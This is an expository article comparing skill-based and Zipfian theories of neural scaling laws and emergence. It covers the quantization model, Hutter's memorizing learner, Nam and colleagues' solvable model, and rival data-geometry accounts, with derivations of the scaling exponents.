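# Skill-based and Zipfian theories of neural scaling and emergence: Hutter, Nam and colleagues, and Arora and Goyal

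## Scaling laws, Zipf's law and the quantization model

Neural scaling laws describe how a neural network's performance improves with more parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), training data or training time. The improvement is smooth and predictable, yet much of what a network learns looks like a collection of separate items, such as how to add two numbers or which capital belongs to which country. Skill-based theories connect the two by assuming that a network learns many distinct skills, some of which are needed for prediction far more often than others. Marcus Hutter developed such a theory in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal followed in 2023 with a theory about combinations of skills, and Nam, Fonseca, Lee, Mingard and Louis in 2024 with a model whose learning curves they could solve exactly. The quantization model, which Michaud, Liu and colleagues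 introduced in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), is a convenient standard of comparison because one short argument gives its scaling exponents for parameters, data and training time.

### Loss and scaling exponents

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average penalty for its predictions, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is partly random. The loss above this minimum is called the excess loss.

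A scaling law is an observed pattern in which excess loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the amount of data D or the training time T. The power is called the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in the resource cuts excess loss by a factor of ten. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, cite a parameter-scaling exponent of about 0.5 for image classifiers but only about 0.076 for language models. With an exponent of 0.076, a hundredfold increase cuts excess loss by roughly 30 per cent, and halving the excess loss takes about nine thousand times as many parameters. The language-model trend held over at least five orders of magnitude in size. A theory of scaling has to explain why the loss follows a power law and why the exponent for language is so small.

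### Zipf's law and the puzzle of abrupt abilities

Zipf's law is a much older power law. In a long text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. More generally, in a Zipf distribution the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(α+1), where α is a positive number. When α is small, the long tail of rare items makes up a large share of all occurrences. Items beyond the hundredth make up about 13 per cent of occurrences when α = 0.4 and about 65 per cent when α = 0.083.

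*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from the Zipf distribution of words, whereas skill-based theories apply the Zipf distribution to skills. It first derives a power law for the growth of vocabulary with the length of a text and then, under further assumptions, one for the growth of the text's entropy, or information content. Neural scaling laws follow from the entropy power law when data, parameters and computing power are limited.

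They do so partly to explain why individual abilities can appear abruptly while average loss falls smoothly along a power law. When researchers test one ability at a time, larger models sometimes succeed where smaller ones fail completely, and the change can come within a narrow range of sizes. Such jumps are the striking form of emergence, the appearance of an ability as scale grows. Michaud and colleagues note that Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues attribute these jumps to scoring, since all-or-nothing marks can make steady progress look sudden.

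### The model and its exponents

Michaud and colleagues call a skill a "quantum", by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy. Their model rests on three hypotheses. First, a prediction problem such as modelling internet text breaks up into a countable set of skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Second, some skills reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness, and scaling up only adds the next skills in that order. Third, the frequencies with which the skills are used follow a power law, where the share of samples p_i for which the i-th skill matters is proportional to 1/i^(α+1).

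Two simplifications make the derivation easy. Each sample needs at most one skill, and every skill has the same effect where it applies, lowering the loss from b to a. A network with the n most frequent skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + …).

The bracket on the right is the tail of the Zipf distribution beyond rank n. An integral of 1/x^(α+1) from n to infinity approximates the tail, up to a constant factor, and equals n^(−α)/α. Hence

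excess loss = L − a ∝ n^(−α).

The result depends little on the equal-effect assumption. Suppose that, without the relevant skill, a model knows only how common each answer is, so that lacking a rarer skill raises the loss more on the examples that need it. The result then gains a slowly varying logarithmic factor but otherwise remains a power law.

If every skill takes C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about N/C skills, and its excess loss falls as N^(−α).

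For data, suppose a network needs τ examples to learn a skill. A training set of D samples contains about D × p_i examples of the i-th skill, so the rarest skill the network can learn, the n-th, satisfies D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to 1/n^(α+1), the number of learned skills n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Hutter had already derived this exponent in 2021 for a learner that needs only one example of each skill. The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because each new skill is rarer than the last. At α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills takes twice the parameters but about 2.6 times the data. Training time has the same exponent as data if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

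In this model, each skill emerges suddenly, but the average over many skills improves smoothly. Scores therefore jump on a test that depends on one skill, or on several close together in the list, and improve gradually on a test that draws on skills scattered along the list.

### Multitask sparse parity

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset, called multitask sparse parity, that satisfies the hypotheses by construction. Each input is a string of bits with two parts, the control bits and the task bits. Exactly one control bit is switched on, and its position determines the task. The task bits are random. Each task has a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and the answer is 0 if the bits at those positions add up to an even number and 1 if they add up to an odd number.

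In a miniature version with four tasks and eight task bits, an input might be 0100 01100110. The second control bit is on, so this is task 2. If task 2 depends on task bits 2 and 7, both are 1, so their sum is even and the answer is 0. Learning task 2 doesn't help with task 3, which depends on other positions. Task frequencies follow a Zipf distribution.

The main experiment used 500 tasks, 100 task bits, three relevant positions per task and α = 0.4. With these settings, the most common task makes up about a third of the samples and the least common about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and the training sets had 10,000 to five million samples. Mean loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, in parameters, data and training steps, but the loss on any one task stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The networks learned the tasks approximately in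 order of frequency.

The theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29 for training steps, but the measured exponent was about 0.45, because rare tasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes. When Michaud and colleagues varied α, the parameter exponent was below α for small values and above it for large ones. The data exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. They suspected that this gap came from early stopping, which ends a run when test loss is at its lowest, since the number of tasks that networks eventually learned did grow about as fast as the theory requires. The experiment shows that hidden jumps can add up to a smooth power law, but the simple formulas for the exponents were off by a fair margin, even on data designed to fit the theory.

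### Evidence from the Pythia models

To study natural text, which comes with no list of tasks, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. They measured the loss of seven models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the input and output tables), on about ten million tokens of test text. A fit to the six smallest models gave a parameter exponent of 0.083. They excluded the largest because it deviated from the trend.

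The loss on individual tokens followed a more mixed pattern than in the toy dataset. On some tokens it dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The quantization model can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills at once. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes. But under that assumption, a smooth curve is no longer evidence against discrete skills. A sharp drop is not firm evidence for them either, because there was only one training run at each size and, as Michaud and colleagues point out, the drop might be noise.

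Their most direct test was to look for the skills themselves. For each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted correctly and with high confidence, they computed the gradient, which measures how the loss on that token responds to a small change in each parameter. They then clustered tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that similar gradients suggest the model uses the same internal mechanism. Many clusters made sense, such as one made up of places where the text continues a numerical sequence.

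If each cluster corresponds to a skill, cluster sizes should follow the Zipf distribution. An α of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 when size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. That is consistent with the prediction, but even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from about 0.04 to 0.44, a tenfold range in the parameter exponent. When they ran the same method on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4, it returned about −1.1. The clusters are better evidence that small language models have recognisable skills than that those skills occur at the predicted frequencies.

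### Doubts about discreteness, and a joint law

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete underneath. They conceded that language models typically improve gradually, and that treating scaling as a smooth process might be simpler than supposing that most predictions depend on many hidden jumps. They also doubted that skills are independent, since some may be prerequisites for others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also questions independence, and adds that researchers have to find the skills after training and that what they find often matches nothing a person would recognise as a skill. In support of hidden jumps, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that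 were not visible in the mean.

Another weakness of the 2023 model is that it treats parameters and data as separate bottlenecks, although in practice a larger network can make up for a shortage of data. Michaud revisited the model in a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, the essay makes the number of skills a function of both parameters and data. That number is proportional to N when data is unlimited and grows as D^(1/(α+1)) when parameters are unlimited, so the 2023 model's two exponents are limiting cases. Between these limits, in the joint law that Xu and colleagues tested, the benefit of extra data depends on the size of the model.

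The standard alternative, the Chinchilla law, adds one term for parameters to another for data, so a larger dataset should help small and large models equally. Xu and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, with repeated passes over the same text. Larger models gained more from extra data. The joint law's typical error was 0.0125, against 0.0265 for Chinchilla, with one fewer adjustable constant. A version with an extra constant, which controls how sharply one bottleneck gives way to the other, reduced the error to 0.0080. It also best predicted the results for the largest dataset when fitted only to the smaller ones.

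That supports the way the model combines parameters and data, at least for small models and repeated text. It isn't evidence of discreteness, because the formula needs only some quantity n that both resources limit, and n could equally measure how finely a network approximates something smooth. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still adapts the discrete version to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also learn more efficiently from ordinary text.

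### The smooth-approximation account

The main rival theory explains scaling by the geometry of the data rather than by skills. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network maps its data onto a manifold, a smooth surface of d dimensions, and uses added parameters to divide it into smaller patches, with a linear estimate in each. Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss about sixteenfold, which gives an exponent of about 4/d. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to dataset size, where extra samples refine the approximation in the same way.

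The 4/d rule worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to imitate other networks whose number of inputs they controlled. It matched language less well, where an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions but they measured at least 90 inside a small GPT-2 model. This does not refute the theory, which requires only that the exponent be no smaller than 4/d, but it leaves the exponent for language unexplained. Bahri and colleagues tested their version of the theory on images.

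The two accounts may each be right for different kinds of data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory, the physics of how random connections form clusters, to describe datasets that consist of either one dominant low-dimensional manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law.

The two theories disagree most plainly about data. Bahri and colleagues expect the exponents for parameters and data to be equal when each is measured with the other resource plentiful, whereas the quantization model makes the data exponent smaller. Published measurements have not settled the question. Michaud and colleagues reviewed a compilation of earlier studies and found that most results from one of them, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, had the smaller data exponent their model predicts, but they judged the evidence as a whole too messy to support or contradict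 the model. Sharma and Kaplan, citing the same study among others, wrote that data exponents are in almost all cases slightly larger than parameter exponents. For language the predicted gap is tiny, since a parameter exponent α of 0.083 implies a data exponent of 0.077.

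## Hutter's memorizing learner and the source of its power law

Marcus Hutter of DeepMind derived the data exponent α/(α+1) in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), using about the simplest learner that can produce it. He started from a mismatch between textbook statistics and measured scaling laws. Given D independent examples, a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters can estimate each parameter to within about 1/√D. Excess loss then falls with an exponent of 1/2 if the loss grows in proportion to the estimation error, or 1 if it grows with the square of the error, as a language model's log loss does near its minimum. Large networks show exponents well below 1/2. Hutter conjectured that no finite model can explain them, and that the data must contain an unlimited number of things to learn.

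### The learner and its expected error

Hutter calls these things features and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Each example consists of one feature and its label, and a given feature always has the same label. For instance, a feature might be a word and the label its part of speech. Feature i appears with probability p_i, regardless of what came before. The learner stores every example in a table. It recalls the label of any feature already in the table and fails on any new one, because the labels of other features don't help it.

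The learner therefore makes an error on feature i only if feature i comes up in the test, which has probability p_i, and all D training examples missed it, which has probability (1 − p_i)^D. Adding up over all features gives the expected error:

E(D) = p_1(1 − p_1)^D + p_2(1 − p_2)^D + p_3(1 − p_3)^D + …

Hutter notes that Anne Chao had studied the same quantity in 1981 as the probability of discovering a new species.

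Very common features add almost nothing to this sum because the learner has already seen them, and very rare features add little because they rarely appear. After 1,000 examples, a feature with a frequency of one in 100 contributes about 0.0000004 to the error, one in 1,000 contributes about 0.0004, and one in 100,000 contributes about 0.00001. The contribution is largest when p_i is about 1/D, where it equals about 1/(eD), with e ≈ 2.718.

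To find the exponent, Hutter estimates how many features have frequencies near 1/D. In a Zipf distribution p_i is proportional to 1/i^(α+1), so a frequency of 1/D occurs at a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). The number of features within, say, a factor of two of that frequency grows at the same rate. Multiplying this number by the contribution of each gives

E(D) ∝ D^(1/(α+1)) × 1/D = D^(−α/(α+1)).

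The exponent is right for every α, but when α is small, most of the error comes from features with frequencies far below 1/D. Each contributes little, but there are very many of them. Features with frequencies below 1/(100D) account for about 11 per cent of the error when α = 1 and about 69 per cent when α = 0.1. Their total contribution still shrinks at the same rate as D grows, because the unseen features always begin at a frequency near 1/D.

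For α = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and halving the error takes four times as much data. For α = 0.1 the exponent is 1/11, and halving the error takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times as much. The constant in front of the power law stays between about 0.89 and 1.21 for α up to 1. After a million examples, the learner fails on roughly one item in a thousand when α = 1 and one in three when α = 0.1.

These results hold under some changes to the set-up. A different loss function usually only multiplies the error by a constant. If the labels are noisy, the learner has to average over repeated observations of a feature, which adds an error term that falls as 1/D for squared loss. The Zipf term still keeps its exponent.

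### Other distributions, and a real text

Small exponents require a long tail of rare features. If there are m equally common features, the expected error is (1 − 1/m)^D, which decays exponentially, as about e^(−D/m). If the frequencies themselves fall exponentially with rank, the number of features with frequency near 1/D stays roughly constant as D grows, so the error falls as 1/D, with an exponent of 1. Steeper distributions still give roughly the same 1/D law. Power laws are therefore common in Hutter's model, but most have exponents much larger than those measured in practice.

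Hutter also tried real word frequencies, using the first 20,469 words of "book1", a file in the Calgary Corpus, which is a standard collection for testing data compression. The learner's error depends only on which words it has seen, so the word counts determine the learning curve for any task that gives each word a fixed label, and he didn't need to train a network. The counts were close to a Zipf distribution with α near 0, and a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well.

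The theory can't predict the exponent of that power law, because at α = 0 the formula gives zero, which would mean no improvement. The frequencies also can't add up to one over an infinite vocabulary, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finite text has a finite vocabulary, and more than half of the distinct words in this one occur only once, so they share the lowest frequency, one in 20,469. The learning curve is then a sum of finitely many exponentials, which roughly follows a power law for moderate D. For large D only the rarest words are left to learn, and the error falls exponentially, faster than the fitted curve. The fitted exponent thus describes a limited range of dataset sizes for one text.

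### Comparison with the quantization model

In Hutter's model, each feature emerges as suddenly as possible, because one example takes the learner from certain failure to certain success. The average over many features still improves gradually, as in the quantization model. That model, however, requires τ examples of each skill and also covers the number of parameters, which Hutter leaves out. He does cover training time indirectly. If a network sees each example only once, and its size and the number of examples per step stay fixed, then data, steps and compute grow in proportion, so the power law has the same exponent for all three.

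Features are also learned less strictly in order of frequency in Hutter's model. A feature that appears once in the training set on average has only about a 63 per cent chance of appearing at all, so the learner will miss some features while learning rarer ones.

Michaud and colleagues object that this randomness gives Hutter's curves high variance, and argue that a threshold τ well above one makes them steadier. Hutter's own results show high variance under one way of scoring. In his basic set-up, he tests a run on a single item after each training example, so the measured error is either 0 or 1. When the expected error is 1 per cent, the standard deviation is about 10 per cent, ten times the mean, so a smooth curve requires averaging over far more than a hundred runs.

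Most of that noise comes from testing on one item. Hutter also averaged the error over all predictions so far in a run. For Zipf data this time-averaged error has the same exponent, and its standard deviation shrinks relative to its mean as D^(−1/(2+2α)). For α = 1, this ratio falls tenfold for every ten-thousandfold increase in data. A single run was enough for a good curve. Testing on a large set of items reduces the noise about as well. With α = 1 and 10,000 training examples, chance differences in which features the training set contains produce a standard deviation of less than a tenth of the mean error.

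The variance objection is therefore weak when applied to learning curves as researchers normally measure them. A better reason for the threshold is that networks usually need more than one example. For instance, no learner could work out which bits matter in a sparse parity task from a single sample.

### Inputs the learner has never seen

Neural networks often answer correctly on inputs that are not in their training data, but Hutter's learner never does. Hutter called the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, but believed it captures at least one true reason for the observed scaling with data.

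Hutter answered the objection by dividing all possible inputs into cells, each containing only inputs similar enough to share an answer. A learner that has seen one member of a cell can then handle the rest, and the analysis carries over almost unchanged with cells in place of features. This works only if the cells are fixed in advance and don't depend on the amount of data. Hutter thought it more plausible that a learner would form its cells from the data, which would change the scaling.

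Hutter's learner could be made to generalize by letting it answer correctly whenever a new input lies within a small distance of a training example. With enough data, it then becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the closest stored example. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface, its error falls as D^(−c/d) for some constant c, as in the smooth-approximation account. Depending on how the cells form, Hutter's reply can therefore turn his model into that account, its main rival. It's also unclear whether the Zipf assumption would still hold, since neighbouring features in his model can have completely unrelated labels.

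### Whether Zipf frequencies set the exponent

Ari Brill's percolation model, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, covers both cells and smooth approximation. Brill treats inputs as points on a high-dimensional grid and links neighbouring points at random. Two points are linked when the same function gives the right answer at both, so each cluster of linked points is a separate task. Sparse links produce many finite clusters. If links are plentiful, one giant cluster forms, which is the smooth-approximation case. At the threshold between these regimes, in six or more dimensions, percolation theory gives a size for the k-th largest cluster proportional to 1/k², so α = 1. Brill thus derives the Zipf distribution that Hutter assumed, and predicts a data exponent of 0.5.

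Even here, the exponent doesn't always come from the cluster frequencies. A network also has to approximate the function within each cluster, and clusters at the threshold are four-dimensional, so that part of the error falls as D^(−c/4). The total error falls at the slower of this rate and the one set by the cluster frequencies. For ReLU networks, which compute piecewise linear functions, c is at least 4, so the cluster frequencies limit the overall rate.

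Brill's simulations matched the formulas, but instead of a neural network they used a form of nearest-neighbour regression that took each point's cluster as an input. The prediction also differs from measurements of language models. The Chinchilla study reported a data exponent of 0.28, and a reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues gave 0.37. Brill suggests that language models could still become more data-efficient, but the gap could equally mean that α = 1 is wrong for language.

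In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) used artificial languages to test the role of frequencies. Their grammar starts with a class label and uses rules to replace it with a short string of hidden symbols, then each hidden symbol with a string of lower-level symbols, and so on down to visible tokens. Each symbol has several possible rules. They gave the rules at one level Zipf frequencies and made the rules at every other level equally likely.

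In the first task, a network has to name the label from the visible tokens. If all rules are equally likely, the error stays high and then drops around a particular dataset size. With Zipf frequencies, the error still goes through a long initial phase, which lasts longer for deeper hierarchies, and then falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Deep convolutional networks followed the predicted curves closely. They couldn't have done this by memorizing whole inputs, because any one input is too rare to recur. They had to learn the rules, and rarer rules took more data. Hutter's exponent can therefore hold for a network that generalizes, if the features are rules rather than inputs.

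In next-token prediction, a network begins by memorizing which token follows each short string, and its excess loss at this stage falls at Hutter's rate. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart confirmed this using transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one layer, on a grammar with a single level. But in a deeper grammar, further progress depends on using longer contexts to work out the higher levels. For one of their experiments, with 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol, the theory predicts that each additional level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the excess loss by a factor of four, which gives an exponent of 1/3 whatever the value of α. Four-layer transformers showed the same long-run decay whether the rules were equally likely, Zipf-distributed or reduced to a single rule per symbol. The frequencies affected only the details of the curve and the final loss.

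This is awkward for Hutter's explanation of language models, because these models are trained to predict the next token. But the grammars are much simpler than natural language, with a fixed tree shape and a Zipf distribution at only one level.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the idea of lengthening contexts to real text. Their theory uses two measurements. The first is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. If H_n is the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, its excess over its eventual minimum falls as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them. They model this correlation as falling as n^(−β).

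With D tokens of training text, sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D. Correlations between tokens n apart weaken as n^(−β), so the longest useful context grows as D^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is mainly the uncertainty that a longer context would remove. That uncertainty falls as n^(−γ) with context length n, so the excess loss falls as D^(−γ/(2β)).

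For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts a data exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which predicts 0.141. Models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA, trained from scratch, improved at rates consistent with these predictions. The agreement is impressive because the theory has no constants to adjust to the learning curves. However, γ comes from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts directly isn't feasible. Different architectures did give similar values. In these tests, the models also made use of only a few tens of tokens of context, far fewer than large language models use.

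Word frequencies don't appear in this formula, but they could matter by influencing γ. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* suggests one way this could happen. It derives a power law for entropy, known as Hilberg's hypothesis, which is closely related to the decay of H_n. To get from vocabulary growth (Heaps' law) to entropy, the paper assumes text like that of a "Santa Fe process", in which each token pairs a fact's number with its truth value. No fact follows entirely from the others, so every newly mentioned fact adds information. The paper's author, Łukasz Dębowski, had described such processes before 2021 and regards Hutter's model as a rediscovery of them.

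For general text, the argument gives only an upper limit on the data exponent. Dębowski cites an estimate of about 0.8 for the exponent in Hilberg's hypothesis, which puts the limit at 0.2. The predictions for TinyStories and WikiText are below this limit, as is the exponent of about 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for large language models. Chinchilla's exponents are above it, so the estimate of 0.8, which comes from smaller collections of text, may not hold at Chinchilla's scale.

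Power-law scaling may not require power-law data. According to a summary by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov found power-law scaling on data without explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs, in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

Conversely, a network could show the exponent α/(α+1) for reasons unrelated to feature frequencies. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, traces Hutter's formula to earlier research on debugging, assembly and repair work, and derives the same exponent from gradient descent on a fixed dataset. In a simple approximation, the error in gradient descent splits into independent components, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. If the rates follow 1/i^(α+1) and the initial size of each component is proportional to its rate, the total has the same form as Hutter's sum,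 with training steps in place of examples. Researchers can't tell the two mechanisms apart from the shape of a learning curve, but they can test whether the frequencies matter by changing them while keeping the rest of the task the same, as Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart did.

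## The solvable model of Nam and colleagues

The quantization model assumes that a network learns each skill abruptly, and that the time this takes is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. Michaud and colleagues didn't derive either assumption from how networks train. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap with a model that keeps one feature of neural networks, the multiplication of weights in successive layers, which is enough to produce a delay followed by a rapid rise.

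### Two trainable numbers per skill

Nam and colleagues use multitask sparse parity, but with squared error as the loss. They write each skill as a function that gives the right answer, +1 or −1, on that skill's inputs and 0 on all others. These functions are built into the model, so it only has to learn how strongly to apply each one, not which bits matter. It multiplies each function by two trainable numbers, a and b, which stand for the weights in two layers of a network. Their product, R = ab, is the skill strength, and learning is complete when R reaches a target value S.

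If a skill makes up a share p of the samples, it contributes p(S − ab)²/2 to the average loss. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the slope of the loss. With a learning rate η,

rate of change of a = η p b (S − ab)

rate of change of b = η p a (S − ab).

By the product rule, R changes at the rate η p (a² + b²)(S − R). If a and b start out equal and positive, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2R and

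rate of change of R = 2η × p × R × (S − R).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes population growth with a ceiling. Andrew Saxe and colleagues had earlier found the same S-shaped growth in linear networks. If R₀ is the starting strength, the solution after training time T is

R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηpST)).

The delay comes from the factor R. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so when both are tiny, both gradients are tiny too. If a skill starts at one millionth of its full strength, it takes about 10.9 units of time to reach 5 per cent of full strength, but only another 5.9 to reach 95 per cent, where one unit is 1/(2ηpS). The skill therefore emerges late and fast over training time, but still continuously. A skill ten times rarer follows the same curve ten times as slowly.

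If a single trainable number w replaced a and b, its rate of change would be ηp(S − w). Growth would be fastest at the start and then slow down, with no delay.

### The exponents

When training is complete, the basic model has learned a skill if the data contained even one example of it, because the skill's function is built in. Its expected loss as a function of data is therefore proportional to Hutter's sum and has the same exponent. A model with N skill functions lacks all skills rarer than those N, which gives the same parameter exponent as the quantization model.

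| Limiting resource | Exponent | Value for α = 0.6 | Cut in excess loss from a hundredfold increase | Already known from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | 5.6-fold | Michaud and colleagues |
| Data | α/(α+1) | 0.375 | 5.6-fold | Hutter, Michaud and colleagues |
| Parameters | α | 0.6 | 16-fold | Michaud and colleagues |
| Compute, optimally divided | α/(α+2) | 0.23 | 2.9-fold | (new) |

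Nam and colleagues added the compute exponent to the earlier skill-based theories, though they note that Blake Bordelon and colleagues had used a similar derivation for another solvable model. Compute, C, here means N × T. The best way to divide compute between N and T is to train the model just long enough to learn the rarest skill it has room for, which makes T proportional to N^(α+1). Compute then grows as N^(α+2). Since the loss falls as N^(−α), it falls as C^(−α/(α+2)). Nam and colleagues also derived the constants in front of the power laws and proved how plentiful the other resources must be for each law to hold.

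When α is small, a simulation needs a very large number of skills to match the time law. With α = 0.1 and 50,000 skills, the simulated loss fell faster than the law predicts. In an infinite Zipf distribution with this α, about a third of all occurrences would belong to skills beyond the 50,000th, which the simulation leaves out.

The version with one trainable number per skill has the same exponents for time, data and parameters, so a power law in the loss is not evidence that skills emerge after a delay. In this model the power law comes from the skill frequencies, and the delay comes from multiplying two trainable numbers for each skill.

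### Predicting when a network learns each skill

A real network has to learn the skill functions, so Nam and colleagues added one adjustable constant to the model for each resource. They set these constants by training a two-layer network on a single skill. They then trained networks on five skills with α = 0.6 and compared the results with the model, without further adjustment. The most common skill made up about 59 per cent of the samples and the rarest about 4.5 per cent.

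For training time, the constant is a factor B that multiplies each skill function and so multiplies the learning speed by B². The single-skill network had B² = 1/22, so it learned 22 times as slowly as the basic model. For data, the network needed about 800 examples of the skill. In the five-skill dataset, the first skill should therefore be complete at about 1,350 samples and the fifth at about 18,000. For size, one skill needed four hidden units. The model assigns units to skills in order of frequency, so the second skill gets units only when the first has all four.

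The calibrated model predicted reasonably well when the other skills would appear as training time, data or width increased. Because the frequencies were known, this amounts to showing that a single learning curve, stretched according to each skill's rarity, describes all five. The quantization model had assumed much the same thing. Five skills with a thirteenfold range of frequencies are too few to measure a scaling exponent, however, so these experiments test the account of emergence in real networks but not the power laws.

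Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer on five skills with α = 0.9. The time the k-th skill took to reach 5 per cent of full strength grew as k^(α+1), as the model predicts. By this rule, the fifth skill takes about 21 times as long to emerge as the first.

They report a mismatch for each resource:

- **Time:** Skills emerged in the two-layer network about when predicted but took longer to reach full strength. The network builds a parity function out of several hidden units, which learn at different speeds, and the slowest ones stretch out the end of the curve.
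- **Data:** The network learned more abruptly than the model. In the model, even a few examples of a rare skill bring partial learning. Nam and colleagues suggest that the network treats them as noise among the examples of common skills.
- **Parameters:** Results varied widely between runs. With ten hidden units, the model predicts two complete skills and a third at half strength. Most runs learned the first two almost completely and the third to between 50 and 92 per cent, but one learned the fourth skill instead of the third, and another failed to learn the second.

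### One skill after another, or many at once

To explain why a network without built-in skill functions behaves like a model in which skills can't interfere with one another, Nam and colleagues suggest that training proceeds in stages, with the network finishing each skill before it begins the next. They also use this picture to derive the time exponent intuitively.

By their own formulas, only the first few skills are learned strictly one after another. A skill's waiting time and the time it then takes to rise both grow as k^(α+1), but the gap between the starts of neighbouring skills grows only about as fast as k^α. If α = 0.6 and the initial strength is one millionth of full strength, we can count a skill as starting at 5 per cent of full strength and finishing at 95 per cent. In the time units used above, with p the frequency of the first skill, the third skill then finishes at 97, just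 before the fourth starts at 100. The fourth finishes at 154, after the fifth has started at 143, and all later skills overlap too. When the hundredth skill starts, 23 earlier ones are unfinished. To keep the first hundred in strict sequence, the initial strength would have to be about 10^(−161) of full strength.

The exponent stays the same because a skill's progress depends only on T × p, its frequency multiplied by the training time. If T grows by a factor of 2^(α+1), the skill at rank 200 is as far along as the skill at rank 100 was before, and the same holds for every other doubling of rank. There are now twice as many skills at each stage of learning, but each is rarer by a factor of 2^(α+1), so the total loss is multiplied by 2 × 2^(−(α+1)) = 2^(−α). A loss that falls by a factor of 2^α when time grows by a factor of 2^(α+1) has the exponent α/(α+1). The argument works for any shape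 of learning curve, provided that there are many skills and they all share the same curve.

Nam and colleagues started skills at 1 per cent of full strength in their simulations of the scaling laws. At that level, with α = 0.6, not even the first skill is fully learned before the model begins learning the second, yet the loss still follows the predicted power law.

Overlap could matter more in a network that has to discover its skills, because one hidden unit may respond to several at once. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that the loss can still follow a power law. They trained a two-layer network to imitate a sum of many components whose strengths follow a power law. The network learns each component abruptly after a long plateau, while the total loss falls smoothly. The proof shows, rather than assumes,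 that the components are learned almost separately when the inputs are Gaussian, the components point in perpendicular directions, and the inputs have far more dimensions than there are components. Neither result covers skills that build on one another, a limitation that *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also attributes to the quantization model.

### The data and parameter exponents of language models

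The models of Nam and of Michaud both predict that if the parameter exponent is x, the data exponent should be x/(1 + x), which can be tested without knowing α. Fits that estimate the unavoidable loss separately usually give larger exponents than the 0.083 of the Pythia models, so they allow a better test.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found a data exponent of 0.28, which at first looked like moderate support for the model, since the study's parameter exponent of 0.34 implies 0.25. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the study's training runs from a published plot and repeated the fit. They found a data exponent of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02, about five standard errors above the model's prediction of 0.26. The Chinchilla researchers confirmed that their original fitting procedure had stopped too early.

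The difference affects how to divide additional compute between parameters and data. With a parameter exponent of 0.35 and the predicted data exponent, the best use of ten times the compute would be about 2.7 times the parameters and 3.7 times the data. Under the corrected fit, both should increase by slightly more than a factor of three.

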